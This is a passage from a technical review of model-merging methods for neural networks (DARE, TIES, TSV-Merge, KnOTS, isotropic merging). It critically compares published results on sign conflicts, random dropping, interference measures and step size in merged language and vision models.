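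The flipping and borrowed-sign tests both used (IA)³ vectors, which change activations coordinate by coordinate. They therefore resemble steering vectors more than ordinary task vectors do, although they multiply activations, whereas steering adds to them. The results give some reason to try sign election on steering vectors, but separate experiments are needed to test whether the small entries of a steering vector are as dispensable.

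### Random dropping

DARE ("drop and rescale") needs no judgement about which entries matter. It sets each entry δ of a task vector to zero with probability p, and divides each survivor by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, for example, an entry of 0.002 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 0.02 otherwise. The expected value does not change:

E[δ̂] = p × 0 + (1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ

Each output of a linear layer is a sum of weights times inputs, so its expected value is also unchanged. A single random draw can come close to that value because the random errors in thousands of these products partly cancel.

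Yu and colleagues hypothesised that this thinning would reduce interference in a merge, and Crisostomi gives the same explanation for the method's use in merging. Two independently thinned vectors both keep an entry in the same coordinate with probability (1 − p)², or 1% when p = 0.9. The advantage shrinks as the number of vectors grows. With eight vectors and p = 0.9, the probability that at least one other vector keeps an entry in the same coordinate as a given surviving entry is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. This is consistent with the report in *EMR-Merging* (2024) that DARE generally failed with eight models, though thinning had helped with two or three.

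However, fewer collisions need not mean less interference, because the expectation argument also applies to the sum of the vectors. If A raises a weight by 0.9 and B lowers it by 0.6, the thinned vectors still raise it by 0.3 on average over random draws. A linear layer's expected output is therefore the same as with the plain sum, including any disturbance that B's vector causes on A's inputs, so DARE followed by plain addition should leave interference about the same and add some noise. DARE could have a greater effect when TIES follows it, because sign election treats a lone entry differently from one paired with an entry of the opposite sign.

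### What DARE preserved and what it improved

Yu and colleagues tested DARE on public language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions, solve mathematical problems or write code, and on small BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Dropping 90% of a single model's task vector usually reduced performance only slightly, though the largest instruction model declined sharply. The 70-billion-parameter mathematics model still worked well with 99% dropped, while its 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions failed at that rate.

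Rescaling was essential. Yu and colleagues compared the activations of a thinned mathematics model with those of the intact one. At p = 0.9, the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations stayed above 0.95 with rescaling and fell to about 0.68 without it.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the first diagnosis in *TIES-Merging*, that a few large entries carry the skill and the rest are noise. If that were so, deleting 90% of entries at random would delete about 90% of the large ones too, and most of the skill should be lost. Yu and colleagues found that random dropping with rescaling beat keeping the largest entries in most cases, especially at high drop rates, and they conclude that the small entries contribute something. Many entries seem to contribute to the same outputs, so a random sample of them, rescaled, can replace the full set. Keeping the largest entries works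 for a different reason, which is that they already supply much of the vector's effect. Rescaling them as well makes the effect too large. When Yu and colleagues removed the smallest 70% of entries from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and rescaled the rest, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 46.70 to 0.37.

For merging, they combined an instruction model, a mathematics model and a code model, all fine-tuned from Llama-2-13B.

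| Model | Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for that skill | 67.20 | 64.22 | 23.78 |
| Task arithmetic | 69.03 | 58.45 | 18.29 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 69.28 | 56.48 | 23.17 |
| TIES | 65.91 | 62.55 | 21.95 |
| TIES with DARE | 72.50 | 58.00 | 29.27 |

*Scores for the three-model merges, from Yu and colleagues.*

DARE improved coding and reduced mathematical performance with both methods. Yu and colleagues highlight improvements of the DARE merges over single specialists, which credits DARE with the benefits of merging itself. For instance, they report a relative gain of 3.18% in mathematics from merging the mathematics and instruction models, but that merge scored 66.26 with DARE and 66.34 without it. The code specialist was also a weak baseline, since the instruction model scored 36.59 on the same coding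 test, higher than any of the three-model merges.

DARE's gains were larger with TIES, partly because TIES alone did badly on some pairs. Merging the instruction and code models with TIES gave a coding score of 0, which DARE raised to 18.29; task arithmetic without DARE reached 31.70. Yu and colleagues suggest that trimming by magnitude removed useful entries when TIES was used alone, but mostly zeros after DARE. If so, DARE prevented damage from the trimming step, and the gain is not evidence that collisions caused the low score. Yu and colleagues tested TIES with 50%, 70% or 90% of the entries kept, well above the 20% that Yadav and colleagues recommend.

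For the small classifiers, DARE changed the average score by between −0.03% and 0.84%, depending on the merging method, after a search over nine drop rates. Yu and colleagues also used DARE in two merges of 7-billion-parameter models. One of these ranked first on a public leaderboard in January 2024, scoring 75.49 against 75.29 for the better-known of its parent models, but they gave no score for the same merge without DARE.

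### When random dropping fails

An unchanged expected value does not limit the error in any one draw. The variance of a thinned entry is

Var(δ̂) = δ² × p/(1 − p)

so its standard deviation is 3 times the size of the entry at p = 0.9 and about 10 times at p = 0.99. A user draws the random pattern once and keeps it, and has no chance to average over several draws. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, make this objection and derive a bound on the actual change in a layer's output. The bound grows as p approaches 1, and it is larger when the products of weight change and input have a large mean or vary widely.

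They confirmed the problem on BERT, where dropping 99% of the task vector reduced accuracy on a sentiment test from 90.25% to 51.00%, about the same as guessing between two answers. Dividing the remaining entries by a number larger than 1 − p, chosen on validation data, raised accuracy to 85.64%. This correction deliberately changes the update's expected value, because a smaller update with less noise works better than one that is correct only on average.

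Random dropping fails at much lower drop rates when task vectors are large. Yu and colleagues tested a code model built on Code Llama, which had undergone long additional training from Llama 2. Many of the model's weights differed from Llama 2's by more than 0.01, whereas the changes in most fine-tuned models they examined were below 0.002. Dropping 10% of the code model's changes from Llama 2 reduced its HumanEval score from 63.41 to 0. In a merge, the noise from dropping can also make the update too long. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a collapsed merge of two Qwen models in which DARE at p = 0.9 produced an update 2.85 times as long as the plain average.

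### A later comparison on eight language models

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas in *STAR* while evaluating their own method, which removes weak directions from each weight change instead of small entries. They merged eight versions of Flan-T5-large, each fine-tuned with LoRA on a different language task, and divided the merged model's score on each task by the score of the version fine-tuned for that task.

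| Method | Average relative to specialists |
|---|---|
| Task arithmetic, coefficient 0.125 | 91.67% |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 91.78% |
| TIES, top 20% | 93.83% |
| TIES with DARE | 93.71% |
| STAR | 95.30% |

Researchers with no stake in TIES found that it recovered 2.16 points, about a quarter of the loss. Their baseline was not strong, though. It used a coefficient of 0.125, which for eight vectors is exactly the plain mean, so the comparison does not establish that TIES would beat task arithmetic with a tuned coefficient. DARE made almost no difference to either method, even at the best of nine drop rates, which is consistent with the expectation argument for plain addition.

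On the smaller Flan-T5-base, TIES merges of six models did worse than the original model before fine-tuning. Other later tests on language models also found that these methods either gave no improvement or reduced performance. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) found that conflicts between individual weights correlated little with which merges failed.

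## Independent re-tests and measurements of interference in language models

Yadav and colleagues argued that sign conflicts harm merging mainly by showing that a merge improves when its signs are correct. Later studies measure the vectors or the effect of adding them, and several apply TIES to models that Yadav and colleagues did not use. In these studies, sign conflicts account for less of the performance lost in merging than the TIES diagnosis suggests. The results also show that the effect of changing the merged update's size can easily be mistaken for the effect of resolving a conflict.

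### Merged specialists and a jointly trained model

In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) compared merging with joint training on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates simulated apps and hidden tests check whether it completed the task. McClendon trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on three copies of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned a high score in the model's own attempts. Two copies were specialists, one trained only on the easiest tasks and the other only on tasks of medium difficulty. The third trained on both. McClendon merged the two specialists with TIES and with RAM+, which averages the entries that both specialists changed and slightly enlarges those that only one changed.

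| Model | Tasks completed | Mean partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.6% | not available |
| Specialist, easy tasks | 12.5% | 0.38 |
| Specialist, medium tasks | 13.7% | 0.52 |
| Specialists merged with RAM+ | 15.5% | 0.46 |
| Specialists merged with TIES | 14.3% | 0.45 |
| Joint training | 16.1% | 0.54 |

*Results on 168 test tasks, from McClendon. Partial credit is the share of a task's hidden tests that the model passed.*

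All the trained models beat the original, but none of the differences among them in completed tasks was statistically significant. The experiment had little chance of detecting a difference. The joint model solved 12 tasks that the TIES merge failed, and the TIES merge solved 9 that the joint model failed. To be significantly better at the usual 5% level, one model would have had to solve at least 16 of these 21 tasks, a gap of 6.5 percentage points over the full set of 168. Another 63 tasks were so hard that almost every model failed them, and McClendon trained each model only once.

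The joint model and the specialist for medium tasks both scored significantly higher than both merges on partial credit, which is a more sensitive measure than completed tasks. McClendon declines to conclude that merging reduces capability, because the merges completed slightly more tasks than that specialist and because a second training run might have changed the order. Both cautions are reasonable, but they also mean that the tie in completed tasks shows only that this test could not distinguish merging from joint training, not that the two are equal.

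McClendon attributes the tie to the geometry of the two task vectors, which had a cosine similarity between 0.06 and 0.10. Of the entries that one specialist had changed noticeably, the other had also changed about 65%, and the signs agreed in 51.9% of these shared entries. The overlap is weak evidence about the tasks, because both adapters attach to the same matrices and the product BA changes nearly every entry of each.

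The low cosine between the specialists is not an artefact of LoRA. Two random adapters of the same shape had a cosine below 0.0001, while one specialist's task vectors at two points in its training had a cosine of about 0.8. The cosine between specialists rose from 0.002 after the first round of training to 0.103 after the ninth, so they learned a small amount in common. McClendon infers that methods based on signs or overlap had little to correct and came close to plain averaging, but the experiment included no plain average or sum to test this.

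### What a count of sign conflicts adds to the cosine

An agreement of 51.9% means that nearly half of the shared entries had opposite signs, which is about the same share as in two unrelated vectors. The disagreement may therefore be less serious than the TIES diagnosis suggests.

The expected rate follows from the angle between the vectors, provided that their entries are roughly normally distributed around zero. Let the two entries in a coordinate have correlation r. They behave like the projections of one random point in a plane onto two lines separated by an angle θ, where cos θ = r. The projections have opposite signs only if the point falls in one of two wedges, each with angle θ. That happens with probability 2θ/2π, or θ/π, and so

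P(same sign) = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

When the mean entry is close to zero, r is the cosine similarity. The formula gives 51.9% for r = 0.06, exactly the rate that McClendon measured, and 53.2% for r = 0.10. This calculation, which McClendon does not make, implies that the sign count contains almost no information beyond the cosine, because the number of conflicts could have been predicted by knowing that the vectors are nearly orthogonal.

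*Altair-Nidhogg* applies the same formula to specialists whose vectors have a much higher cosine, 0.45 on average. The formula predicts 65.0% agreement, and the measured rate was 66.5%. Even this agreement came from how the vectors were defined, not from any similarity between the skills. Each vector was a specialist minus the same plain fine-tuned model, so every vector included the accidents of that model's training, with a minus sign. Subtracting that model from two other plain models, which had no speciality, gave vectors with a cosine of 0.50.

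A sign count may still be informative after trimming has removed most entries. Among entries in the largest fifth of both vectors, the encoder specialists' signs matched 88% of the time, leaving sign conflicts in about 12% for TIES to resolve. The conflict rate over all entries would have been about a third.

The formula does not depend on what the vectors are used for, so it should also hold for steering vectors whose entries are close to normally distributed. The vectors for the concise and expert tones have a cosine of −0.45, for which the formula predicts opposite signs in about 65% of coordinates. A high count of sign conflicts between two steering vectors would then follow from their negative cosine, so it would not be independent evidence that sign conflict causes interference.

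### Measuring non-additivity in the model's output

In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) measured what a model does when two task vectors are added to it, whereas angles and signs describe the vectors themselves. They trained rank-16 adapters for mathematics, code, following instructions and safe answers, mostly on Qwen2.5 models, with three runs per adapter that differed only in random seed. For each pair of task vectors, they tested every combination of the coefficients α and β from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2. This produced a 7 × 7 grid of models, with the original model in one corner and a single vector applied along each of the two edges that meet there.

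For each prompt they recorded the logits ℓ, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. If the vectors acted independently, the logits of a merged model would be

ℓ_add(α, β) = ℓ(α, 0) + ℓ(0, β) − ℓ(0, 0)

This is the same calculation as in the formal emails example, but with logits instead of a judge's scores. The prediction uses each vector's measured effect at the same coefficient, so it already accounts for effects that aren't proportional to the coefficient, and any remaining error comes from combining the vectors.

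Zhu and colleagues then turned the logits into probabilities and compared them by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions that is 0 when they are identical. Their interaction ratio is

R = (divergence between merged model and additive prediction) / (divergence between merged model and original model)

with both parts averaged over 60 prompts and the 36 models that contain some of each vector. A ratio of 5% means that the departure from additivity is a twentieth as large as the whole change in output. To keep long vectors from dominating, they first rescaled all task vectors to the same length.

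| Type of prompt | Code + mathematics | Code + safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.9% | 3.0% | +0.1 |
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | +6.0 |
| Instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | +7.6 |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | +2.0 |

*Interaction ratios for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, from Zhu and colleagues. Differences are in percentage points.*

The same two vectors can thus be almost additive on one type of prompt and clearly non-additive on another. No single number computed from the weights can capture this, because the weights are the same for every type of prompt. The differences on code and instruction prompts also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and, at a larger size, in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. They remained under full fine-tuning in a model with half a billion parameters, but fell from 6.2 to 4.4 points on code prompts and from 5.3 to 3.0 on instructions.

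Zhu and colleagues added two extreme cases to see what counts as a large ratio. Combining a code vector with a random vector of the same length gave ratios of 0.1% to 0.5%, so length alone causes little interaction. Combining two code vectors from different seeds gave a mean ratio of 9.3% on code prompts, higher than the 8.5% for code and safety. They had expected vectors for the same task to combine almost perfectly.

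That result shows that non-additivity is not the same as harm. If either of two vectors is enough to make the model able to write code, adding both cannot produce the sum of their separate gains. The ratio counts this saturation as interaction, although the merged model may have lost nothing. It also counts combinations that work better than predicted. A high ratio means that the separate effects are a poor guide to the joint effect, and another test is needed to tell whether the joint effect is worse.

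Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the ratio can be predicted for new pairs. Before training adapters for summarising and translation, they recorded a prediction that these would interact strongly with safety and instructions, moderately with code, and weakly with mathematics. Averaged over six types of prompt, the ratio was higher for the "strong" pair than for the "weak" pair in all eight comparisons. The ratios ranged from 6.1% for mathematics and translation to 16.6% for safety and translation.

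The score of 8 out of 8 is weaker evidence than it appears because the pairs share adapters. Only twelve assignments of the labels were possible, so a perfect score had a 1 in 12 (8.3%) probability of occurring by chance. Distinctions between strong and moderate pairs held in only five of eight comparisons, and on mathematics prompts alone the predictions were less accurate than chance. Still, the rough ordering from earlier tasks predicted interactions better than geometry did. Zhu and colleagues examined cosine similarity, sign conflicts and the overlap of singular vectors, and report that these summaries of the weights failed to predict which new pairs would interact.

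### The effect of the prompt format

In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept the wording of the task the same and changed only its layout. On 60 public coding problems in plain form, the ratio for code and safety was 6.9 points higher than the ratio for code and mathematics. When they put the same problems into the instruction template used for every training example, the difference fell to 0.3 points. They predicted a similar fall with ChatML, a chat layout that was not used to train the adapters, but the difference grew to 12.5 points.

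They conclude that a merge can pass a test in the training format even though its interference is intact. The explanation they cite from a companion paper, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, supports a milder reading. In that paper, other phrasings of the training format made the denominator of the ratio 11 to 35 times as large. The adapters respond most strongly to the layout they were trained on, so the merged model moves much further from the original, and the same departure from additivity becomes a small fraction of the total. For a user who always prompts in the training format, that small fraction may describe the problem accurately. The larger ratios matter to users who prompt the model in other ways.

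The ratio covers only the first token of the response, so it is unclear how much it matters for finished answers. When Zhu and colleagues extended the measurement to complete reference answers, they found a difference of 3.7 points on code and 1.9 points on mathematics, where the first token had shown none. They also ran the generated programs on two coding benchmarks. The interaction in the share of problems solved differed between the two pairs by 4.1 points on one benchmark and −0.1 on the other, with margins of error wide enough to include both zero and a sizeable effect.

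Researchers who add steering vectors could use the same design almost unchanged, since it needs only the model's output with neither vector, with each alone, and with both. But they would have to measure on the kinds of prompts users will send, because two vectors whose effects appear additive on one kind of prompt may interfere on another.

### Conflict repair and the size of the update

Zhu and colleagues also combined their vectors by TIES. The merged model moved only 40% to 70% as far as it did when they added the vectors, and the additive prediction was too large in every case. The measured discrepancy grew by a factor of 1.4 to 7. This does not show that TIES made interference worse, because, as the researchers point out, the additive prediction is a fair reference only for plain addition. They do not settle what the reference for TIES should be.

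The shrinkage confounds every comparison at a fixed coefficient. If TIES and plain addition both use λ = 1, the TIES model stays closer to the original model. It may then do less damage because it resolved conflicts, or only because it took a smaller step. The bias is reversed when TIES is compared with a plain average, as in the four-entry example, where TIES took the larger step.

*Altair-Nidhogg* allows a comparison between merges that moved the model about equally far. The model is an encoder with 421 million parameters that chooses among described options and writes no text. The researchers fully fine-tuned every version from the same released weights. They trained four plain versions on general data, one of which serves as the reference, and several specialists, each with one change to the training. Four of the specialists got measurably better at handling misleading option names, requests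 to a personnel department, instructions planted in the text, or long irrelevant passages. For each merge, the researchers report the share of the specialists' gains that it kept and the share of 1,065 general test decisions on which it differed from the reference model. The second share roughly measures how far the merge moved the model.

| Merge of four specialists | General decisions changed | Gain kept | Change in general accuracy |
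|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming only | 5.2% | 31% | +0.5 |
| TIES, λ = 0.5 | 5.5% | 36% | +1.1 |
| Plain average (λ = 0.25) | 8.8% | 52% | +1.7 |
| Sign election only | 10.4% | 59% | +1.9 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | 11.0% | 64% | +1.5 |
| Plain sum, λ = 0.5 | 13.4% | 75% | +1.1 |
| TIES, λ = 1.5 | 13.4% | 76% | +1.1 |
| Plain sum, λ = 1 | 24.1% | 42% | −9.0 |

*From* Altair-Nidhogg*, in order of decisions changed. TIES and trimming kept the largest 20% of entries. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.*

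At its usual setting of λ = 1, TIES kept 64% of the gains, compared with 52% for the plain average and 42% for the full sum. A larger coefficient raised its share to 76%, but the plain sum at half strength kept 75%, with the same effect on general accuracy and without trimming or sign election. In every row except the last, the share of the gains kept rises steadily with the number of changed decisions, whatever the method. The last row, the full sum, is an exception because it moves the model too far.

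The two separate tests of the TIES steps fit this reading. Trimming alone kept 31%, close to the 36% that TIES kept at half strength, where it changed about as many decisions as the trimmed merge. The low figure for trimming alone therefore doesn't show that sign election is indispensable. Sign election alone kept more than the plain average, but it also moved the model further. The signs themselves may have some effect, but if so it is small compared with the effect of the step size.

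The differences between methods are also small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% intervals are 38–64% for the average and 50–76% for TIES at λ = 1. Replacing one specialist with a copy from another training run changed the gain kept by up to 8 points for the average and up to 23 points for the full sum. The researchers chose the best coefficients on the same questions they used for scoring, which inflates the scores of both the tuned TIES merge and the half-strength sum.

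Hitit and colleagues found that TIES barely changed public versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, while task arithmetic produced small but regular improvements. Their settings explain much of this difference. They used a coefficient of 1 for task arithmetic and 0.1 for TIES, which kept only the largest 10% of entries. Under the formulas in their paper, an entry that only one of twelve versions retains is added at full size in the task arithmetic merge but at less than 1% of its size in the TIES merge, so the TIES merge has to resemble the original model. The researchers had identified these settings beforehand, so a larger coefficient may have done worse on their models, but the published comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the size of its step.

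A third method in their study, Model Stock, takes a smaller step when the merged models point in different directions. Its merged model also ended up close to the original in both weights and scores. The merges based on singular vectors mostly brought no notable improvement either.

### Loss without conflict between weights

The original experiments on adding CLIP task vectors could not separate the effect of interference from the effect of reducing each vector's strength. *Altair-Nidhogg* separated them by measuring one specialist's skill after adding half of its vector to the plain model, and again after also adding half of a second specialist's vector. Over all twelve ordered pairs, the second vector raised the first skill by an average of 1.4 points, and the largest single loss was 0.7 points. At this strength, the harm came from halving the vectors rather than combining them, since half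 a vector on its own kept an average of only 67% of its specialist's gain.

Averaging the four specialists' output probabilities, without merging their weights, kept 28% of the gains. Sign conflicts can't explain the loss, because the models remained separate. The three models that lack a given skill may outweigh the one that has it. When the researchers instead used the most confident specialist's output for each case, the share rose to 54%, about the same as for the plain average of weights. Some of the loss in a merge therefore comes from averaging a skilled model with three unskilled ones, and resolving sign conflicts will not recover it.

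However, one model can hold all four skills. Two models jointly trained on all the data achieved 116% and 120% of the specialists' gains. They could exceed the specialists because each joint model saw the extra examples for all four skills, while each specialist saw only its own. Joint training beat merging in this study, scoring at least 65 points above the plain average. The encoder tests used skills with large, separately measured gains, whereas McClendon's main test had only a few dozen completed tasks, so the tie there may reflect only the small sample.

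DARE did not reduce the loss in general accuracy from the full-strength sum. Randomly dropping half or nine tenths of the entries left accuracy 9.6 or 9.5 points below the plain model, respectively, slightly worse than the 9.0 points lost without dropping. The expectation argument predicts this for plain addition.

### Two negative results with other possible causes

In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) tested whether the angle between adapters explains how well they combine. They trained adapters for separate subject areas on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then compared two merging rules. The first averaged the weight changes. The second scaled the changes to unit length before averaging their directions, and handled the lengths separately. They reasoned that the second rule should score higher if overlapping directions were the main cause of interference.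 On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the two rules tied, and the angles between adapters only weakly predicted the merged score.

Their conclusion that geometry matters little may be right, but the test provides little support for it. The merged Llama models answered about 0.5% of the questions correctly and the merged Mistral models about 1.2%, and nothing could have predicted scores so close to zero well. The second rule also doesn't remove any overlap. It changes the weight of long and short adapters and the length of the result, but adapters that pointed in similar directions still do. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the real cause is nonlinear processing that the adapters share, but their experiments do not measure this processing.

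In *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging*, Le, Yin and colleagues (2026) merged two fully fine-tuned models with 3 billion parameters to get one that reasons more briefly. Both models predict how many stars a user will give a product, but only one writes out its reasoning first. In preliminary tests TIES consistently produced no usable output, so the researchers reported it only in combination with DARE. Even then, they could score only the answers that followed the required format.

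On those answers, the combination had a mean error of 0.716 stars for books, compared with 0.674 for task arithmetic. For Yelp businesses, its error was slightly lower than task arithmetic's, at 0.759 compared with 0.772. These comparisons are biased in favour of the combination if the unreadable answers were also the harder cases.

Le and colleagues suspect that sign conflicts made TIES unstable, but they did not test this, and their models' different starting points could also explain the instability. The reasoning model started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, while the quick model started from the version without instruction tuning. Both task vectors are measured from the instruction-tuned model, so the quick model's vector includes the change that removes instruction tuning as well as the new skill. Sign election favours large entries whatever their purpose, so it could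 have kept the entries that remove instruction tuning wherever the two vectors disagreed. Merging models with the same starting point would show whether TIES or the mismatch caused the instability.

### Why the results differ

The type of fine-tuning explains some of the disagreement. LoRA updates to the same matrices change nearly all the same entries, so a method that looks for weights only one task needs will find few. McClendon cites measurements on fully trained agents in which reinforcement learning changed between 3.2% and 54.3% of the weights, depending on the agent. Trimming and overlap should be more informative for those agents. But TIES can still fail after full fine-tuning, as it did with the recommendation models, and Lee and colleagues found that it clearly outperformed the plain mean with LoRA.

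The number of models matters because it changes how sign election works. With two vectors, TIES resolves each conflict by keeping the larger entry. With eleven, several small entries can together outweigh a large one, so the result can reflect a rough consensus. Yadav and colleagues found that the advantage of TIES over task arithmetic grew between two and seven tasks. McClendon, Le and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues merged two models at a time, where TIES helps least.

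The remaining differences come largely from what each study measured. A general benchmark average, as in the study of public models, can miss the loss of a particular skill, while a test that requires a strict output format turns a small disturbance into complete failure. Hitit and colleagues also used no chat templates. If the format effect in Zhu and colleagues' experiments is general, this may have exposed more interaction between the merged versions than ordinary users would encounter.

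## Merging methods that measure interference in directions and activations

TIES and DARE treat a task vector as a list of separate numbers. Most of a network's weights belong to matrices, however, and two changes to a matrix can cancel each other even if they never touch the same weight. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and two tasks change its weights by

A = [1 0; 0 1] and B = [0 1; 1 0]

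where the semicolon separates the rows. A and B have no non-zero entry in common, so there are no sign conflicts, and their cosine similarity is 0. But when the input is (1, −1), A adds (1, −1) to the output and B adds (−1, 1), so together they add nothing. When the input is (1, 1), each adds (1, 1), and the sum is twice as strong as either change alone. Sign election would find nothing to repair here.

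Several groups of researchers therefore look for interference between directions instead of coordinates. Singular value decomposition writes a weight change as a sum of parts, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For a given input, each part adds u to the layer's output, scaled by σ times the input's component along v. A steering vector has an output direction and a strength but no input direction, because it is the same for every token.

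### Making the directions orthogonal

In *Task Singular Vectors*, Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025) decomposed the weight changes of CLIP models layer by layer. When they kept only the strongest 3% of components in each layer, average accuracy over 20 tasks fell by just 1.5%.

To measure interference in a layer, they put the output directions of all tasks side by side in a matrix U, the input directions in V, and the strengths on the diagonal of Σ. The score is

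‖(UᵀU − I) Σ (VᵀV − I)‖₁

Each entry of UᵀU is the dot product of two output directions. Subtracting the identity matrix I removes the product of each direction with itself, and directions within one task are already orthogonal, so only the overlap between tasks remains. With one part per task, the score is proportional to |u₁·u₂| × |v₁·v₂|, so two weight changes that write in the same direction don't count as interfering if they respond to unrelated inputs. Steering vectors have no input directions, so only the angle between their outputs can prevent interference.

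Their merging method, TSV-Merge, has three steps for T tasks:

1. Keep the strongest 1/T of the parts of each task's weight change.
2. Replace U by the nearest matrix whose columns are all orthogonal, and do the same with V. If U decomposes into PDQᵀ, the nearest such matrix is PQᵀ.
3. Rebuild the weight change from the new directions and the old strengths, and add it to the original weights.

Two vectors of length 1 can illustrate the second step. If their cosine is −0.45, as it is for the steering vectors for a concise and an expert tone, they are about 117° apart. The step turns each vector by about 13°, which leaves them at a right angle. Along the direction of the first original vector, the sum of the two vectors extends 0.55 units before the step and 0.74 units after it. Orthogonalising thus recovers only part of the cancelled effect, and it slightly changes the direction of both vectors.

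On the smallest CLIP model, TSV-Merge beat task arithmetic by an average of 15.45 percentage points over sets of 8, 14 and 20 tasks. The supplement to *Task Singular Vectors* separates the effects of truncation and orthogonalising on a mid-sized model:

| Version | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 79.6% | 75.9% | 70.8% |
| Truncation only | 79.6% | 74.9% | 70.0% |
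| Orthogonalising only | 84.8% | 79.0% | 73.2% |
| Both (TSV-Merge) | 93.9% | 91.0% | 86.5% |

*Accuracy relative to the specialists, for CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder.*

Truncation alone doesn't help, but orthogonalising works well only with it. A square layer 768 units wide can have at most 768 orthogonal directions. Eight tasks with a full set of directions each would need 6,144, but keeping an eighth of each set reduces the total to 768. The algebra in the supplement implies that, without truncation, orthogonalising a square layer only divides the sum by the number of tasks. Steering doesn't have this problem, because a handful of vectors fit easily into thousands of dimensions.

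The interference score fell and accuracy rose for all three sets of tasks, which Crisostomi takes as confirmation that the score measures something relevant to merging. This evidence is weak because TSV-Merge was designed to lower the score and also changes the model in other ways. The evidence would be stronger if the score could identify bad merges in advance. When Zhu and colleagues tested this in language models using the overlap of singular vectors, the overlap did not predict which pairs would interact.

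### Shared axes for LoRA adapters

In *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots*, Stoica, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) asked why merging methods that work after full fine-tuning do worse with LoRA. They fed the same inputs through the weight changes for different tasks and compared the resulting activations. The activations were very similar across tasks after full fine-tuning, but much less similar with LoRA. They suspect that training fits each adapter's few directions to its own data. The same coordinate may then have unrelated functions in two adapters, which would make a vote on its sign meaningless.

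Their method, KnOTS, gives all the adapters a common set of axes before TIES is applied. It places the weight changes side by side and decomposes them together:

[ΔW₁, …, ΔWₙ] = UΣ[V₁, …, Vₙ]ᵀ

Each change is then ΔWᵢ = UΣVᵢᵀ, with the same output directions U and strengths Σ for every task, so matching entries of V₁ and V₂ now refer to the same output direction. TIES merges the Vᵢ, and multiplying the result by UΣ gives the merged weight change.

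With eight adapters on the smallest CLIP model, TIES and task arithmetic both reached 63.7% of the specialists' accuracy, and TIES with KnOTS reached 68.0%. KnOTS also raised the TIES score from 75.2% to 78.2% on the largest CLIP model, and from 90.0% to 92.9% with six Llama3-8B adapters that judge whether one sentence follows from another. When DARE dropped some of the vectors' entries first, KnOTS added only 0.2 points for the smallest CLIP model and for Llama.

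Plain addition gives the same result in any axes, as Stoica and colleagues point out, because

α₁UΣV₁ᵀ + α₂UΣV₂ᵀ = UΣ(α₁V₁ + α₂V₂)ᵀ

KnOTS therefore gains about 3 to 4 points only by changing which entries TIES trims and which signs it elects, not by making the adapters more compatible. The choice of shared axes also affects the score. Stacking the weight changes to share input directions instead of output directions gave 65.4% on the smallest CLIP model. *PGSB* (2026) objects that KnOTS takes its axes only from the weight changes and ignores the geometry of the original weights.

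KnOTS improved TIES by 6 points at rank 4 and by 4 points at rank 768, where the adapter can change every direction in the layer, so low rank doesn't fully explain the benefit.

Applying sign election to steering vectors calls for caution because its result depends on which axes are chosen. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is the same in any rotated set of axes, because rotating both vectors together preserves their dot product and lengths.

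### Flattening the strengths

In *No Task Left Behind* (2025), Marczak, Magistri and colleagues attribute the loss to uneven strengths. When several tasks use the same direction, a sum adds it several times, and it dominates directions that only one task needs. They decompose the summed weight change into UΣVᵀ and replace every strength with the average strength σ̄, so that the merged change is σ̄UVᵀ. They call this isotropic merging, or Iso-C, because the change is equally strong in all the directions it uses. A second version, Iso-CTS, replaces the weakest fifth of the shared directions with each task's strongest directions among those that the remaining shared directions leave out.

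| Method | Smallest CLIP, 8 tasks | Smallest CLIP, 20 tasks | Largest CLIP, 8 tasks | Largest CLIP, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 70.8 | 60.5 | 84.9 | 74.0 |
| TIES | 75.1 | 63.4 | 86.9 | 75.7 |
| TSV-Merge | 85.9 | 77.1 | 93.0 | 87.7 |
| Iso-C | 86.3 | 75.5 | 94.2 | 87.6 |
| Iso-CTS | 86.2 | 78.1 | 94.7 | 90.1 |
| Separate specialists | 92.8 | 91.3 | 95.8 | 94.7 |

*Average accuracy in per cent, from Marczak and colleagues.*

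With the smallest model and eight tasks, TIES closed about a fifth of the gap between task arithmetic and the specialists, while TSV-Merge and Iso-C each closed about 70%. On these image benchmarks, methods that work with directions recover far more of the lost performance than sign election does.

It is less clear that overlap between tasks is the cause. Iso-C keeps the directions of the plain sum and changes only their strengths, yet it does about as well as TSV-Merge, which separates overlapping directions. When Marczak and colleagues gradually moved the strengths from their original values to their average, accuracy rose on all tasks.

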